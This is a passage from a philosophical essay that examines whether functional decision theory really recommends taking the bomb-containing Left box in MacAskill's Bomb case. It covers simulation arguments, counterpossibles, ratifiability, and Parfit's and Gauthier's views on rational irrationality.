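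Thinking about games does help explain why Bomb seems so different from Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker's disposition works like a promise, while a Left-taker's works like a threat. A promise requires a sacrifice when it succeeds, because the driver believes the hitchhiker and she then has to pay him. A threat requires one when it fails, because the extortionist attacks anyway and the company has to give up its data. People who keep their promises can point to somebody who relied on them, and a company that carries out a failed threat may at least discourage the next extortionist. A Left-taker who sees the bomb is also carrying out a failed threat, but the predictor is already dead and there is nobody else to discourage.

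## Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor ran a simulation of the agent. If it was good enough, the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left and had to choose, so an agent who sees the bomb may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated. The predictor is long dead only if she is real. If she is simulated, he hasn't filled the box yet, so taking Left would burn nobody and would cause him to leave Left empty for the real person.

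If the agent might be the simulation, even CDT would give her a reason to take Left. She also wouldn't be certain what her acts would lead to, so Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't apply to her. The argument works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, because otherwise an agent who sees one can infer that she is real.

### The idea in Newcomb's problem

Before his 2026 paper, Neal made this point about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He argued that the only plausible way to predict people's choices so accurately is to measure their brains and simulate them. He added that if consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists think, the simulation is itself a conscious being. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing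 Machine* (2013). He called the prediction task "you-complete" because a predictor who can do it reliably must have a simulation of you detailed enough to count as another copy of you.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real person to get the money either way. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent takes one box. Neal points out that this figure doesn't depend on what the other copy does. He also finds it strange that earlier writers overlooked the possibility that the agent is the simulation. The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict a person would be to make a replica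 of him and watch what it did, but Lewis didn't ask how the person could know he wasn't the replica.

Armstrong applied the idea to Bomb. He favored taking Left if the simulated agent reads the same note, because "you are almost certainly a simulation".

### Counting the observers in Bomb

Armstrong didn't show how he got those odds, and they depend on what the agent would do. The calculation below is new. It assumes that the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, that the simulated agent sees a bomb and is conscious, and that the simulation ends painlessly as soon as she chooses. The predictor's rare mistakes happen afterwards, when he fills the real box. The agent cares about the real person's life and money whether or not she is that person. She sets her credences by the expected number of observers who see a bomb, counting simulated and real observers equally. As a CDT agent, she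 treats the other copy's choice as fixed.

Suppose she has settled on Right. The simulated agent sees a bomb and takes Right, so the real one nearly always sees a bomb too. The expected numbers of observers are 1 simulated and 1 − ε real, so her credence in being simulated is 1/(2 − ε), or about ½. Taking Left would burn her if she is real and cost almost nothing if she is simulated, so its expected cost is about D/2. Taking Right costs about $100 in either case, because if she is simulated, the real agent finds a bomb and pays. If D is $10 million, Left has an expected cost of about $5 million, compared with $100 for Right. She therefore stays with Right, and would as long as burning was worse than losing about $200.

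Suppose she has settled on Left. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the real one sees a bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. On average, one simulated agent and ε real agents see a bomb, so her credence that she is simulated is 1/(1 + ε), or about 1 − ε. The expected loss from taking Left is about 2εD. Half of this comes from the chance that she is real and about to burn, and the other half from the chance that she is simulated and the predictor will plant a bomb by mistake.

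She would lose about D by taking Right. She is almost certainly the simulated agent, and if she is, taking Right would cause the predictor to plant a bomb in Left. The real person, who is still a Left-taker, would then take Left and burn. Even if she thought the real person would also switch to Right, she would lose $100. So she stays with Left.

| What she has settled on | Credence that she is simulated | Cost of taking Left | Cost of taking Right |
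|---|---|---|---|
| Right | About ½ | About D/2 | About $100 |
| Left | About 1 − ε | About 2εD | About D |

Armstrong's "almost certainly" is therefore true only of Left-takers, since Right-takers should think they are about as likely to be real as not.

These results don't depend much on the method of counting. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call the method used here Thirding and compare it with a rival called Halfing. A Halfer keeps each possible world's original probability and divides it among the observers in that world. Under Halfing, a Left-taker who sees a bomb has a probability of about ε/2 of being real, instead of ε, and she still takes Left. For a Right-taker, the probability of being real is still about ½.

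Running more simulations doesn't strengthen the case for Left either. If the predictor ran a million and acted on one picked at random, a Right-taker would be almost sure that she was simulated, but her choice would have only a one-in-a-million chance of affecting the real box. The benefit of taking Left shrinks in proportion to the risk of being killed, so she still takes Right.

### Policies that support themselves

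In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who might be the simulation takes one box whatever she expected to do beforehand, but in Bomb she has a reason to do whatever she had already settled on. Cooper and colleagues call a policy "ratifiable" if an agent who expects to follow it can't do better by departing from it on a single occasion. Extending a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, they show that the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a CDT agent who sets her credences in the right way. This holds under fairly general conditions, which Bomb with one simulation satisfies, so a Left-taker can defend each of her choices in purely causal terms.

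But a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. Cooper and colleagues give a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with three ratifiable policies. One is never to cooperate. Another, the best policy of all, is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. The third, the worst, is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36.

Bomb also has a third ratifiable policy, which is to toss a very nearly fair coin when a bomb is visible. An agent who follows this policy has no reason to prefer either box. About half the time, the simulated toss comes out Right and the predictor plants a bomb. The real toss then comes out Left about half the time, so she burns with a probability of about ¼, at an expected cost of $2.5 million. No other probability of taking Left would be worse. The policy is unstable, though, because even a slight leaning toward one box would give her a reason to take that box every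 time.

A CDT agent who has settled on Right is stuck in a milder way. Judged in advance, her policy has an expected cost of $100 and the other has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷, but she can't switch to the better policy by making the best choice on each occasion. Conitzer had already shown that this can happen without a predictor or a dispute about credences. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes Three Awakenings, a case with no chance events in which a CDT agent does worse overall by choosing the act that looks best each time.

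An EDT agent can decide, because she treats her choice as evidence of what the other copy does. If she takes Left, she should conclude that both copies take Left, that she is almost certainly the simulated one, and that the real person will find an empty box. If she takes Right, she should expect the real person to pay $100. So she takes Left, even if she was inclined toward Right. The usual claim that EDT recommends Right in Bomb assumes that she knows she is real.

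A CDT agent could pick the ratifiable policy that is best in advance, but she would then be choosing by prior expected utility, which is the standard MacAskill rejects.

### Why would a simulation care?

All of this assumes that a simulated agent wants the real person to do well. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described how someone who didn't care about the real person might conclude that she should take Right. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her.

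Dai thought this version of the Bomb argument works, at least against using UDT for human beings. He called such a person selfish in an "indexical" way, meaning her values refer to "me", whoever that turns out to be. UDT can't represent these values, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". A UDT agent therefore has to care about her copies. Dai didn't think this mattered for designing an AI, since he saw no sense in giving one selfish values, but he thought people plausibly have them.

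Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, and that she takes Right only because she failed to make that beneficial commitment. Dai agreed about the commitment, but said she could answer that she hadn't made it and that Right was now rational given her values. He didn't know how to reply to her unless someone could show that those values were wrong. The other commenter agreed that it would be rational for her to take Right.

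The commenter then suggested that she could still adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counted only copies who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb. UDT would then recommend Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but thought that this would replace her selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind, and that she might well want to think for much longer before making the change.

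Neal doubts that purely indexical selfishness makes sense. The simulated agent's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's, and she is never sure that she isn't that person, so Neal would find it bizarre if she had no sympathy for the real person. He also argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future self.

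That last argument isn't convincing. The woman who wakes up tomorrow will remember today and carry on the same life. But the simulated agent's experiences end when she chooses, and the real person never remembers them. An egoist can care about the continuation of her own experience without caring about everyone who resembles her.

Still, a Left-taker needs very little concern for the real person to stay with Left. Let w be the weight she gives the real person's interests if she is simulated, where 1 means that they matter to her as much as her own would if she were real. By the calculation above, she stays with Left if w is greater than about ε, or one part in a trillion trillion. The threshold is this low because she is so confident that she is simulated. If she has no concern at all, she takes Right. A Right-taker stays with Right even if w is 1.

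### Is anyone inside the simulation?

FDT's supporters had often given Bentham's Bulldog the simulation reply. He objected that a self-interested simulation would care only about itself. He also said that he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm because he is conscious, and a thought experiment can stipulate that the algorithm is not conscious.

A functionalist would say that this stipulation is impossible, at least if the simulation reproduces the agent's thinking in detail. But functionalism is disputed, and someone who rejects it can coherently imagine a simulation that behaves exactly like the agent and experiences nothing. Neal assumes functionalism, but he grants that anyone who thinks such a simulation would lack consciousness can conclude that she is not in one. He would then treat the simulation's forecast like one based on statistics about people of her type, and CDT would give its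 usual answer.

The predictor might also have made his prediction without a simulation, for instance by studying the agent's brain. A commenter on MacAskill's post raised this possibility and suggested the reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be conscious, even if nobody would call it a simulation.

Neal's argument that accurate prediction requires simulation gives this reply some support. He says that a person's choice in Newcomb's problem might depend on whether she happens to remember a certain thing, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and that only a detailed simulation could foresee such things. The argument is weaker in Bomb, because most people would take Right whatever they happened to remember, and a predictor could be extremely accurate about them without modelling their thoughts. People who sincerely say that they would take Left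 are harder to predict. Some of them would lose their nerve, and working out which ones might well require something close to a simulation.

An accurate model of the agent need not contain anyone who sees a bomb. Somebody might prove from the structure of her brain that she would take Left, just as a mathematician can prove what a program will print without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that what matters is whether something behaves as she does, not how it works inside. This is much harder to accept than the idea that she might be a simulation. A person looking at a bomb can wonder whether a computer is generating her experiences, but it is hard to see how she could be part of a proof.

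### If she knows she is real

Someone who takes Left is more like a gambler who has lost a good bet if she might be a simulation, because she still thinks it overwhelmingly likely that taking Left will harm nobody. If she turns out to be real, she burns because of a risk that was reasonable when she took it. But this makes Left easier to accept by removing the shocking part of the original case, which is that MacAskill's agent takes Left knowing that she will burn.

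MacAskill can't restore that knowledge merely by stipulating that she feels certain she is real. A faithful simulation of her would feel equally certain for the same reasons, and would be wrong. Giving her a visible sign that the simulated agent doesn't see, such as a mark on the wall, wouldn't help either. The predictor would then have simulated a different situation, so even UDT would recommend Right, as it does when the simulated agent sees an empty box.

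For his objection, MacAskill needs an agent who knows that she is real even though the predictor correctly modelled how she would respond to everything she sees. She could know this if the predictor's simulation was unconscious, or if the predictor worked out her response by examining her brain. She then can't justify taking Left by hoping that she is the simulation. Some supporters of FDT doubt that it recommends Left when nobody has run a simulation, but if it does, its defenders have to explain why she should take a box that will burn her to death.

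## Whether functional decision theory really says Left

Bomb counts against functional decision theory (FDT) only if the theory gives a definite answer in the case. MacAskill thinks it recommends Left, which he considers a terrible answer. But later in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", which suggests the theory may not be developed enough to give an answer in Bomb.

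### From the function to the empty box

The argument for Left goes like this:

1. The agent sees a bomb in Left and asks what would have happened if her decision function returned "Left" for that input.
2. The predictor's simulation computed the same function on the same input, so it would have returned "Left" too.
3. The predictor would then have predicted Left and, unless he made a mistake, left the box empty.
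4. She would have found Left empty and taken it for free.
5. If her function returned "Right", the same reasoning leads to a bomb in Left and a bill for $100, so "Left" is the better output.

A function has only one output for a given input, so at least one of the suppositions in steps 1 and 5 is a counterpossible. Step 2 determines what else changes along with the output. The rest of the argument is ordinary reasoning about a predictor who follows his rule.

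She can't avoid the counterpossible by supposing only that she takes Left, because Left contains a bomb and she would burn. Schwarz points out that an act's rating under FDT sometimes depends only on scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. In Bomb, the rating of taking a box with a bomb in it depends almost entirely on what happens when the box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the reasoning precise with graphs. A CDT agent has a graph of what causes what. To consider an act, she sets the node for her act and updates only what lies downstream of it. An FDT agent's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions, and she sets one of those instead:

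FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P stands for her probabilities, G for the graph, x for what she has observed and V for utility, and "do" means setting a node by intervention. When she sees a bomb, she uses the observation to pick which node to set, the one for her output on seeing a bomb. She doesn't discard the possibility of an empty box. In Bomb, an arrow runs from that node to the prediction, and another from the prediction to the contents of Left.

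Given this graph, an FDT agent takes Left. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how the agent should arrive at the graph. They wanted an operator that would take any logical sentence and describe the world as it would be if the sentence were true, but they admit they don't know how to define one, so they take the graph as given. They call deriving it from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

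Still, one of their examples leaves little doubt about the answer they would give. A blackmailer has a program that will cost her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 in expectation, so an FDT agent refuses, "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly". This is Bomb with different prices. (They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, presumably a misprint for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

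### What if arithmetic were different?

Schwarz objects that we have no good models for supposing something impossible. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, and the agent's function in fact returns "Right", then supposing that it returns "Left" implies that the box is empty, that it holds a bomb, and every other claim as well.

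He has two further worries. First, an agent who supposes that her function returns "Left" presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that it returns "Right". If it does, her credences violate the rule that she should be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. Second, supposing that her function gives a different output in Bomb might mean supposing that it gives different outputs in other problems too. FDT might then recommend Left in Bomb because of some benefit in another problem.

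MacAskill tried to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. He ended up with a world that had radically different laws of nature, no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post about this problem, lists five ways to read the false sum, each with different consequences. For example, addition might work normally except on those two numbers, "1048" might refer to some other number, or everything to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. Likewise, a different output from FDT might mean a change for one input only, or a change in the whole procedure. The choice of reading matters less in Bomb than it seems to, because Left would have been empty on any reading where the real and simulated agents' outputs change together and the rest of the world stays normal.

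The post also suggests a way around the round square problem. Only the false suppositions lead to contradictions, so one could try to find them, discard them, and keep whatever FDT really recommends. The post's author doubts that this will work. One difficulty is that FDT chooses an output by comparing it with the alternatives, which this method discards.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But they don't yet know which, whereas an agent who has worked out what her function returns has to suppose something she knows is false.

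Demski's reply to MacAskill's draft pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from known facts, so it partly answers Schwarz's worry about credences. But Demski said it had so far produced only an evidential kind of conditional, closer to EDT than to what FDT needs, and he called the remaining difficulty "grave".

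Bentham's Bulldog explains why FDT's supporters can't just use the evidential kind. An agent would then ask what she should expect if she learned her function's output. A gene that merely correlates with two-boxing would matter to her as much as a predictor does, and she would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He calls the resulting theory updateless EDT. An agent who followed it would still take Left in Bomb, since someone who learned in advance that she was a Left-taker would expect the Left box to be empty.

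### The two calculators

Step 2 assumes that the simulation computed the agent's function. MacAskill doubts there is any fact about whether it did. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function as ours and only writes the answer differently. The physical process is the same in both cases, so MacAskill concludes that whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's machine.

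MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of computation, the same physical process implements too many algorithms. If part of the US economy shared the structure of the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay replied that the philosopher David Chalmers has a plausible account of when a physical system implements a computation. Roughly, the system's parts must affect one another as the computation requires, and must be set up to do so for other inputs too. On this view, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. The account excludes many accidental matches, although one system can still implement several computations.

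The labels cause little trouble in Bomb. Suppose the simulation prints "Right" whenever the real agent would take Left. A predictor who took the printout literally would nearly always be wrong. MacAskill's predictor is nearly always right, so the predictor must know how to read the printout. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* treats the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor as an assumption of Newcomb's problem. The same assumption is reasonable for Bomb, where MacAskill says the predictor simulated the agent, but it doesn't help with cases where nobody has specified the connection.

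Another puzzle does affect Bomb. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to him until now and who defects. It seems he should defect too. But if he defects, they are running the same algorithm, so he should cooperate. Cooperating would mean they are running different algorithms, so he should defect.

A Left-taker who sees a bomb can be in a similar position. If the predictor's mistake was in the simulation, the simulated agent took Right while the real one takes Left, so the simulation didn't compute her function correctly. If the simulation was perfect and the predictor made the mistake later, when filling the box, step 2 is fine. MacAskill doesn't specify which mistake the predictor made. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say it doesn't matter, because they think an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it.

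### Does CDT need the impossible too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can do only one thing, yet CDT has her compare the outcomes of several acts. If an FDT agent can't control her decision function, they say, a CDT agent can't control her act either. Demski added that CDT also takes its causal graph as given, so it leaves just as much to be worked out.

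Bentham's Bulldog answers with a passage from Schwarz, who argues that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing. We don't imagine that it outputs two-boxing and you take one box anyway. An agent who decides differently is possible. Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed, so a CDT agent never has to imagine that those conditions determined one act and she did another.

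The critics have the stronger argument here. If the agent in Bomb takes Right, "she takes Left" is false, but it isn't a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that FDT's equation has weaker foundations than CDT's, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Demski had also argued that physics is mathematics, so even physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical. A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system by equations, change its state at some moment and calculate what follows, without assuming any false mathematics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

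### Brain scans and passports

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. So FDT still implies that the agent should take Left in the earlier variant of the case, where the predictor analyses her brain instead of simulating her.

The case is different if the predictor relies on nationality, MacAskill's example of a mere correlate. Suppose it puts a bomb in Left for the English, who nearly always take Right, and leaves Left empty for the Scots, who nearly always take Left. An Englishwoman who sees a bomb would still be English if her decision function returned "Left", and the bomb would still be there. Under FDT she should therefore take Right and pay the $100, as she should under CDT and EDT.

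MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. A predictor might know how you have acted before, or paint a box your favorite color because you will struggle not to pick it up. He concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's main attraction.

Demski accepted that FDT might two-box against such weak predictors, but he thought that some of these correlations could come from how people reason. For example, 10% of Scots might have read a certain fairy tale as children that affects how they choose. If a Scot in that group imagines choosing differently, she should perhaps imagine the others doing so too. But a change in the choices of 10% of Scots might not be enough to alter the prediction.

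It follows that two women could see identical bombs, left by equally reliable predictors, and under FDT it could be right for the first to burn and the second to pay, because the first woman's predictor studied her brain and the second's checked her passport. MacAskill finds such differences arbitrary. He imagines a physical process that influences both the choice and the contents of the box, and gradually makes it more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change has to switch which choice is right under FDT.

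Demski replied that every decision theory's recommendations switch suddenly at some point. CDT's recommendation changes as soon as one option's expected value exceeds another's. But at that point the two options are almost equally good by CDT's own standard, so the choice between them matters little. The same defense works for FDT only if subjunctive dependence weakens gradually, and nobody has worked out how to measure its degree.

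### Left without counterpossibles

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski explained that FDT was an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories and was vague partly by design. UDT is more definite, and it chooses Left by finding the best strategy in a one-player game, without supposing anything impossible.

Schwarz saw no reason for an FDT agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggested that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which would let FDT avoid such falsehoods too. In Bomb, this change leads to Left by the same arithmetic.

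Drawing the game tree still requires deciding what the prediction depends on. If the predictor studies the agent's brain, he responds to her strategy. If he goes by nationality, which a chance move sets at the start of the tree, her strategy has no effect on the bomb, so her best strategy is to take Right when she sees a bomb. The tree shows this difference but not the reason for it, though MacAskill's description of Bomb settles which tree fits the case.

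So even if FDT turns out to be undefined, the objection still applies to UDT, and UDT's supporters can't answer it by pointing to an unsolved problem about logic.

### Pragmatic FDT

The July 2026 response to Bentham's Bulldog that compared Bomb to ransomware also proposed a "pragmatic" FDT, which avoids counterpossibles and doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process once she has relabelled the inputs and outputs. For each match, she finds the plan that would do best if the other process followed it too, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She adopts the best of these plans if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

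She looks for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, and checking a predictor's record. The two calculators match after relabelling. A hidden match with the US economy is useful to her only if she can find it and gain from it. She ignores predictions based on her nationality because it isn't an output of her decision process.

A faithful simulation is one of the easiest matches to recognize, so pragmatic FDT seems to recommend Left in Bomb, though less readily than the original theory does. Suppose that if the simulation doesn't match the agent's decision process, the bomb is there whatever she would do. Then, by the same arithmetic as for an agent who doubts what she sees, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.999% sure of the match (with D at $10 million).

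The procedure also doesn't specify whether she should value her plans before or after taking the bomb into account. If she values them before, Left is the better plan. If she values them after, taking Left only burns her to death, so she follows CDT and pays to take Right. The response describes burning as a drawback of a good policy, which makes sense only if she values her plans in advance. Pragmatic FDT therefore replaces the counterpossibles with something more usable, but it still needs prior expected utility to recommend Left.

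### Saying nothing and saying something absurd

Bentham's Bulldog claims both that nobody can derive an answer from FDT in any situation and that FDT's answer in Bomb is crazy. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because FDT's answer can't be crazy if FDT doesn't give one.

He can hold both claims conditionally, and he does speak of the judgments that FDT "supposedly" gives. FDT has no answer in Bomb if nobody can say what would follow from a different output. If somebody can, its answer is Left, which he thinks is absurd. MacAskill can argue the same way, since he thinks major work might repair some of FDT's other faults but not this one. However, the more certain a critic is that FDT has no answer in Bomb, the less he can use the case as evidence against it.

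The charge that FDT gives no verdict is also weaker in Bomb than in almost any other case. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog exempts cases where two algorithms' outputs are perfectly correlated. A predictor who runs an exact simulation and makes mistakes only when filling the box fits that exemption. The ways of completing FDT give different verdicts about genes and passports, but they all recommend Left in Bomb as long as the agent evaluates her options in advance. A supporter who hopes the finished theory will recommend Right needs a version that also recommends that the hitchhiker pay her driver.

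## From a good disposition to a rational act

Suppose that FDT and UDT do recommend Left. Their critics can still agree that, before the predictor studies her, an agent is better off as a Left-taker. They disagree about what follows once she is looking at the bomb. The argument for Left has two premises:

1. Before the predictor studies her, the best disposition for the agent to have is to take Left even if she sees a bomb there.
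2. If a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational to take Left on seeing the bomb.

The first premise follows from the expected costs worked out earlier, which are a tiny fraction of a cent for a Left-taker and about $100 for a Right-taker. Bentham's Bulldog accepts it, writing that being disposed to take Left makes you better off "in expectation timelessly", meaning that the disposition has the higher prior expected utility. If 10²⁴ agents faced Bomb as Left-takers, they would save about $10²⁶ between them, but about one of them would burn and never get a share of the savings.

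So the dispute is about the second premise. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a theory of rational choice is about what it is sensible to do at the time of acting, and that which dispositions are good to have is a separate question. He thinks FDT's supporters need an argument for treating these as the same question.

### Rational irrationality

Philosophers were arguing about this long before FDT. Schwarz calls it "standard lore" that people are sometimes better off being irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives an example he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the game theorist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into your house and says he will start shooting your children unless, within five minutes, you open the safe where you keep your gold. If you give him the gold, he may kill you all anyway, because you could describe his car to the police. If you refuse, he will probably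 kill one child to show that he means it.

You have a drug that makes people briefly insane, so you drink it. You tell the man that you love your children and ask him to kill them. Threats no longer work on you, and you no longer seem likely to remember his number plate, so his best option is to run.

Taking the drug was rational, but the crazy things you do under its influence are not. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses it to reject the principle, much like premise 2, that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational.

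Parfit also distinguishes an irrational act from an irrational person. In his example, Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she considers this irrational because she judges rationality by her own happiness. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. She can therefore say that some of her acts are irrational but she is not. Someone who takes Left and burns could likewise call the act irrational without calling themselves irrational.

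In another of Parfit's examples, you share an island with someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes you his slave by threatening to set it off. Neither of you can deceive the other, so you free yourself by becoming someone who ignores all threats and believes it is rational to ignore them. He can see that threatening you is now pointless. Then one day he forgets this and tells you to hand over a coconut or he will blow you both up. You refuse, and he sets off the bomb, killing you both.

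Parfit thinks refusing is irrational because it is "disastrous for me and better for no one". His case closely resembles Bomb. In both, the disposition was very likely to work, the other party made a rare mistake, and the agent dies to avoid a trivial loss. But the islander's disposition has at least given him some freedom, whereas a Left-taker who sees a bomb has gained nothing from theirs.

This need not persuade FDT's supporters, who already say that one should refuse the blackmailer. The robbery is more awkward for them, especially in Parfit's version (2001, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*). There the robber knows what the drug does, so he gives up as soon as he sees you take it, and nothing you do afterwards affects him. Still under the drug, you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. These acts come from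 the best disposition you could have had, yet they are plainly irrational, so premise 2 is false as it stands.

But policy-level theories don't need premise 2 in that form. A defender of UDT can replace it with a narrower claim, that an act is rational if the best policy includes it and would do worse without it. Taking Left meets this condition, because an agent who would not take Left on seeing a bomb is a Right-taker and nearly always pays $100. The robbery doesn't refute the narrower claim, because burning the manuscripts does nothing to get rid of the robber, so taking the drug and then burning them is a worse policy than taking the drug and leaving them alone. The coconut case does refute it if you share Parfit's reaction, but someone willing to burn in Bomb probably won't.

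### Rating acts and dispositions separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses two distinctions from moral philosophy to explain the gap between a good disposition and a rational act. One is between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about that. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian may think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by following a rule of almost never lying.

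The other distinction is between direct and indirect theories. A direct theory of acts evaluates each act by its own results. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism is indirect, because it evaluates sets of rules by their results and then evaluates acts by whether they conform to the best set. On such a theory, the right act may have worse results than the alternatives. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly take a similar approach, with decision procedures in place of rules. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival.

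Rules of thumb help a chess player who can't see how the game will end, but if she can give checkmate by moving her queen early, she should do it. If taking Left were just a rule of thumb, the agent in Bomb should drop it too, since the agent can see that Left is fatal. But the disposition to take Left is valuable because a predictor responds to the disposition itself, and an ordinary game of chess has no such predictor.

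Under Global CDT, MacAskill's own view, we evaluate dispositions as directly as acts. In his example, the prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act on a given occasion, but the right sort of person to be is a cooperator if other people can tell what you are like or you will deal with them again. In Bomb, being disposed to take Left is best before the predictor studies you, but taking Left is wrong once you can see the bomb.

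One might object to these verdicts that an agent who really is a Left-taker can't be required to take Right. Parfit discusses the same objection to the self-interest theory, on which the rational act is the one that is best for the agent. He answers that the agent could have acted differently, in the relevant sense, if only her own desires and dispositions stopped her. He also thinks that an acceptable theory can imply that people can't avoid acting irrationally. In the robbery, it would be irrational not to take the drug, but if you take it you will act irrationally. Someone who could choose her disposition before Bomb is in a milder version of this position. She either makes the mistake of remaining a Right-taker or accepts a one in a trillion trillion chance of irrationally burning herself to death.

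Global CDT is consistent, but it does not show that premise 2 is false, because supporters of FDT deny that acts should be rated by their own effects. It does show that we can explain what is good about being a Left-taker without premise 2.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz's CDT agents who are proud or care about others get the benefits of a good disposition without changing their decision theory. In one example, Twinky and her clone are in separate cells. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, because confessing gets her a shorter sentence whatever her clone does.

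Now suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If she confesses, they serve a total of ten years whatever the clone does. If she stays silent, they serve a total of two years when the clone is also silent and ten when the clone confesses. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so a CDT agent with these preferences stays silent.

Schwarz uses this to answer the idea that evolution should have favored people who make "irrational" choices. It could instead have favored people with pride, a vengeful streak or concern for others, who do just as well while choosing rationally. This plausibly explains why so many of us would keep a promise or defy a blackmailer.

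It is harder to apply to Bomb. If burning is otherwise as bad as losing $10 million, a CDT agent who sees the bomb would take Left only if she valued sticking to her policy at more than $9,999,900. A designer who knew the predictor was coming might give her this preference to save her $100. But she would then prefer burning to paying the $100, so the case would no longer be MacAskill's, in which she would much rather pay. Schwarz has no reason to want such an agent anyway, because he thinks situations like the transparent Newcomb problem practically never arise in worlds like ours.

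### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Some philosophers have defended something like premise 2. The best known, David Gauthier, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit you more. He called people disposed to cooperate with others like themselves "constrained maximizers". Other people can often see our intentions, so constrained maximizers can enter useful agreements from which people who would cheat are excluded. As Parfit summarizes the view, a disposition is rational if having it is best for us in expectation, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

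Parfit's examples led Gauthier to revise this view, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of it. On version A, it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. Gauthier at first accepted what this implies about the coconut. Version A also implies that, in Bomb, an agent who made herself a Left-taker for good reasons should take Left, even though she will burn.

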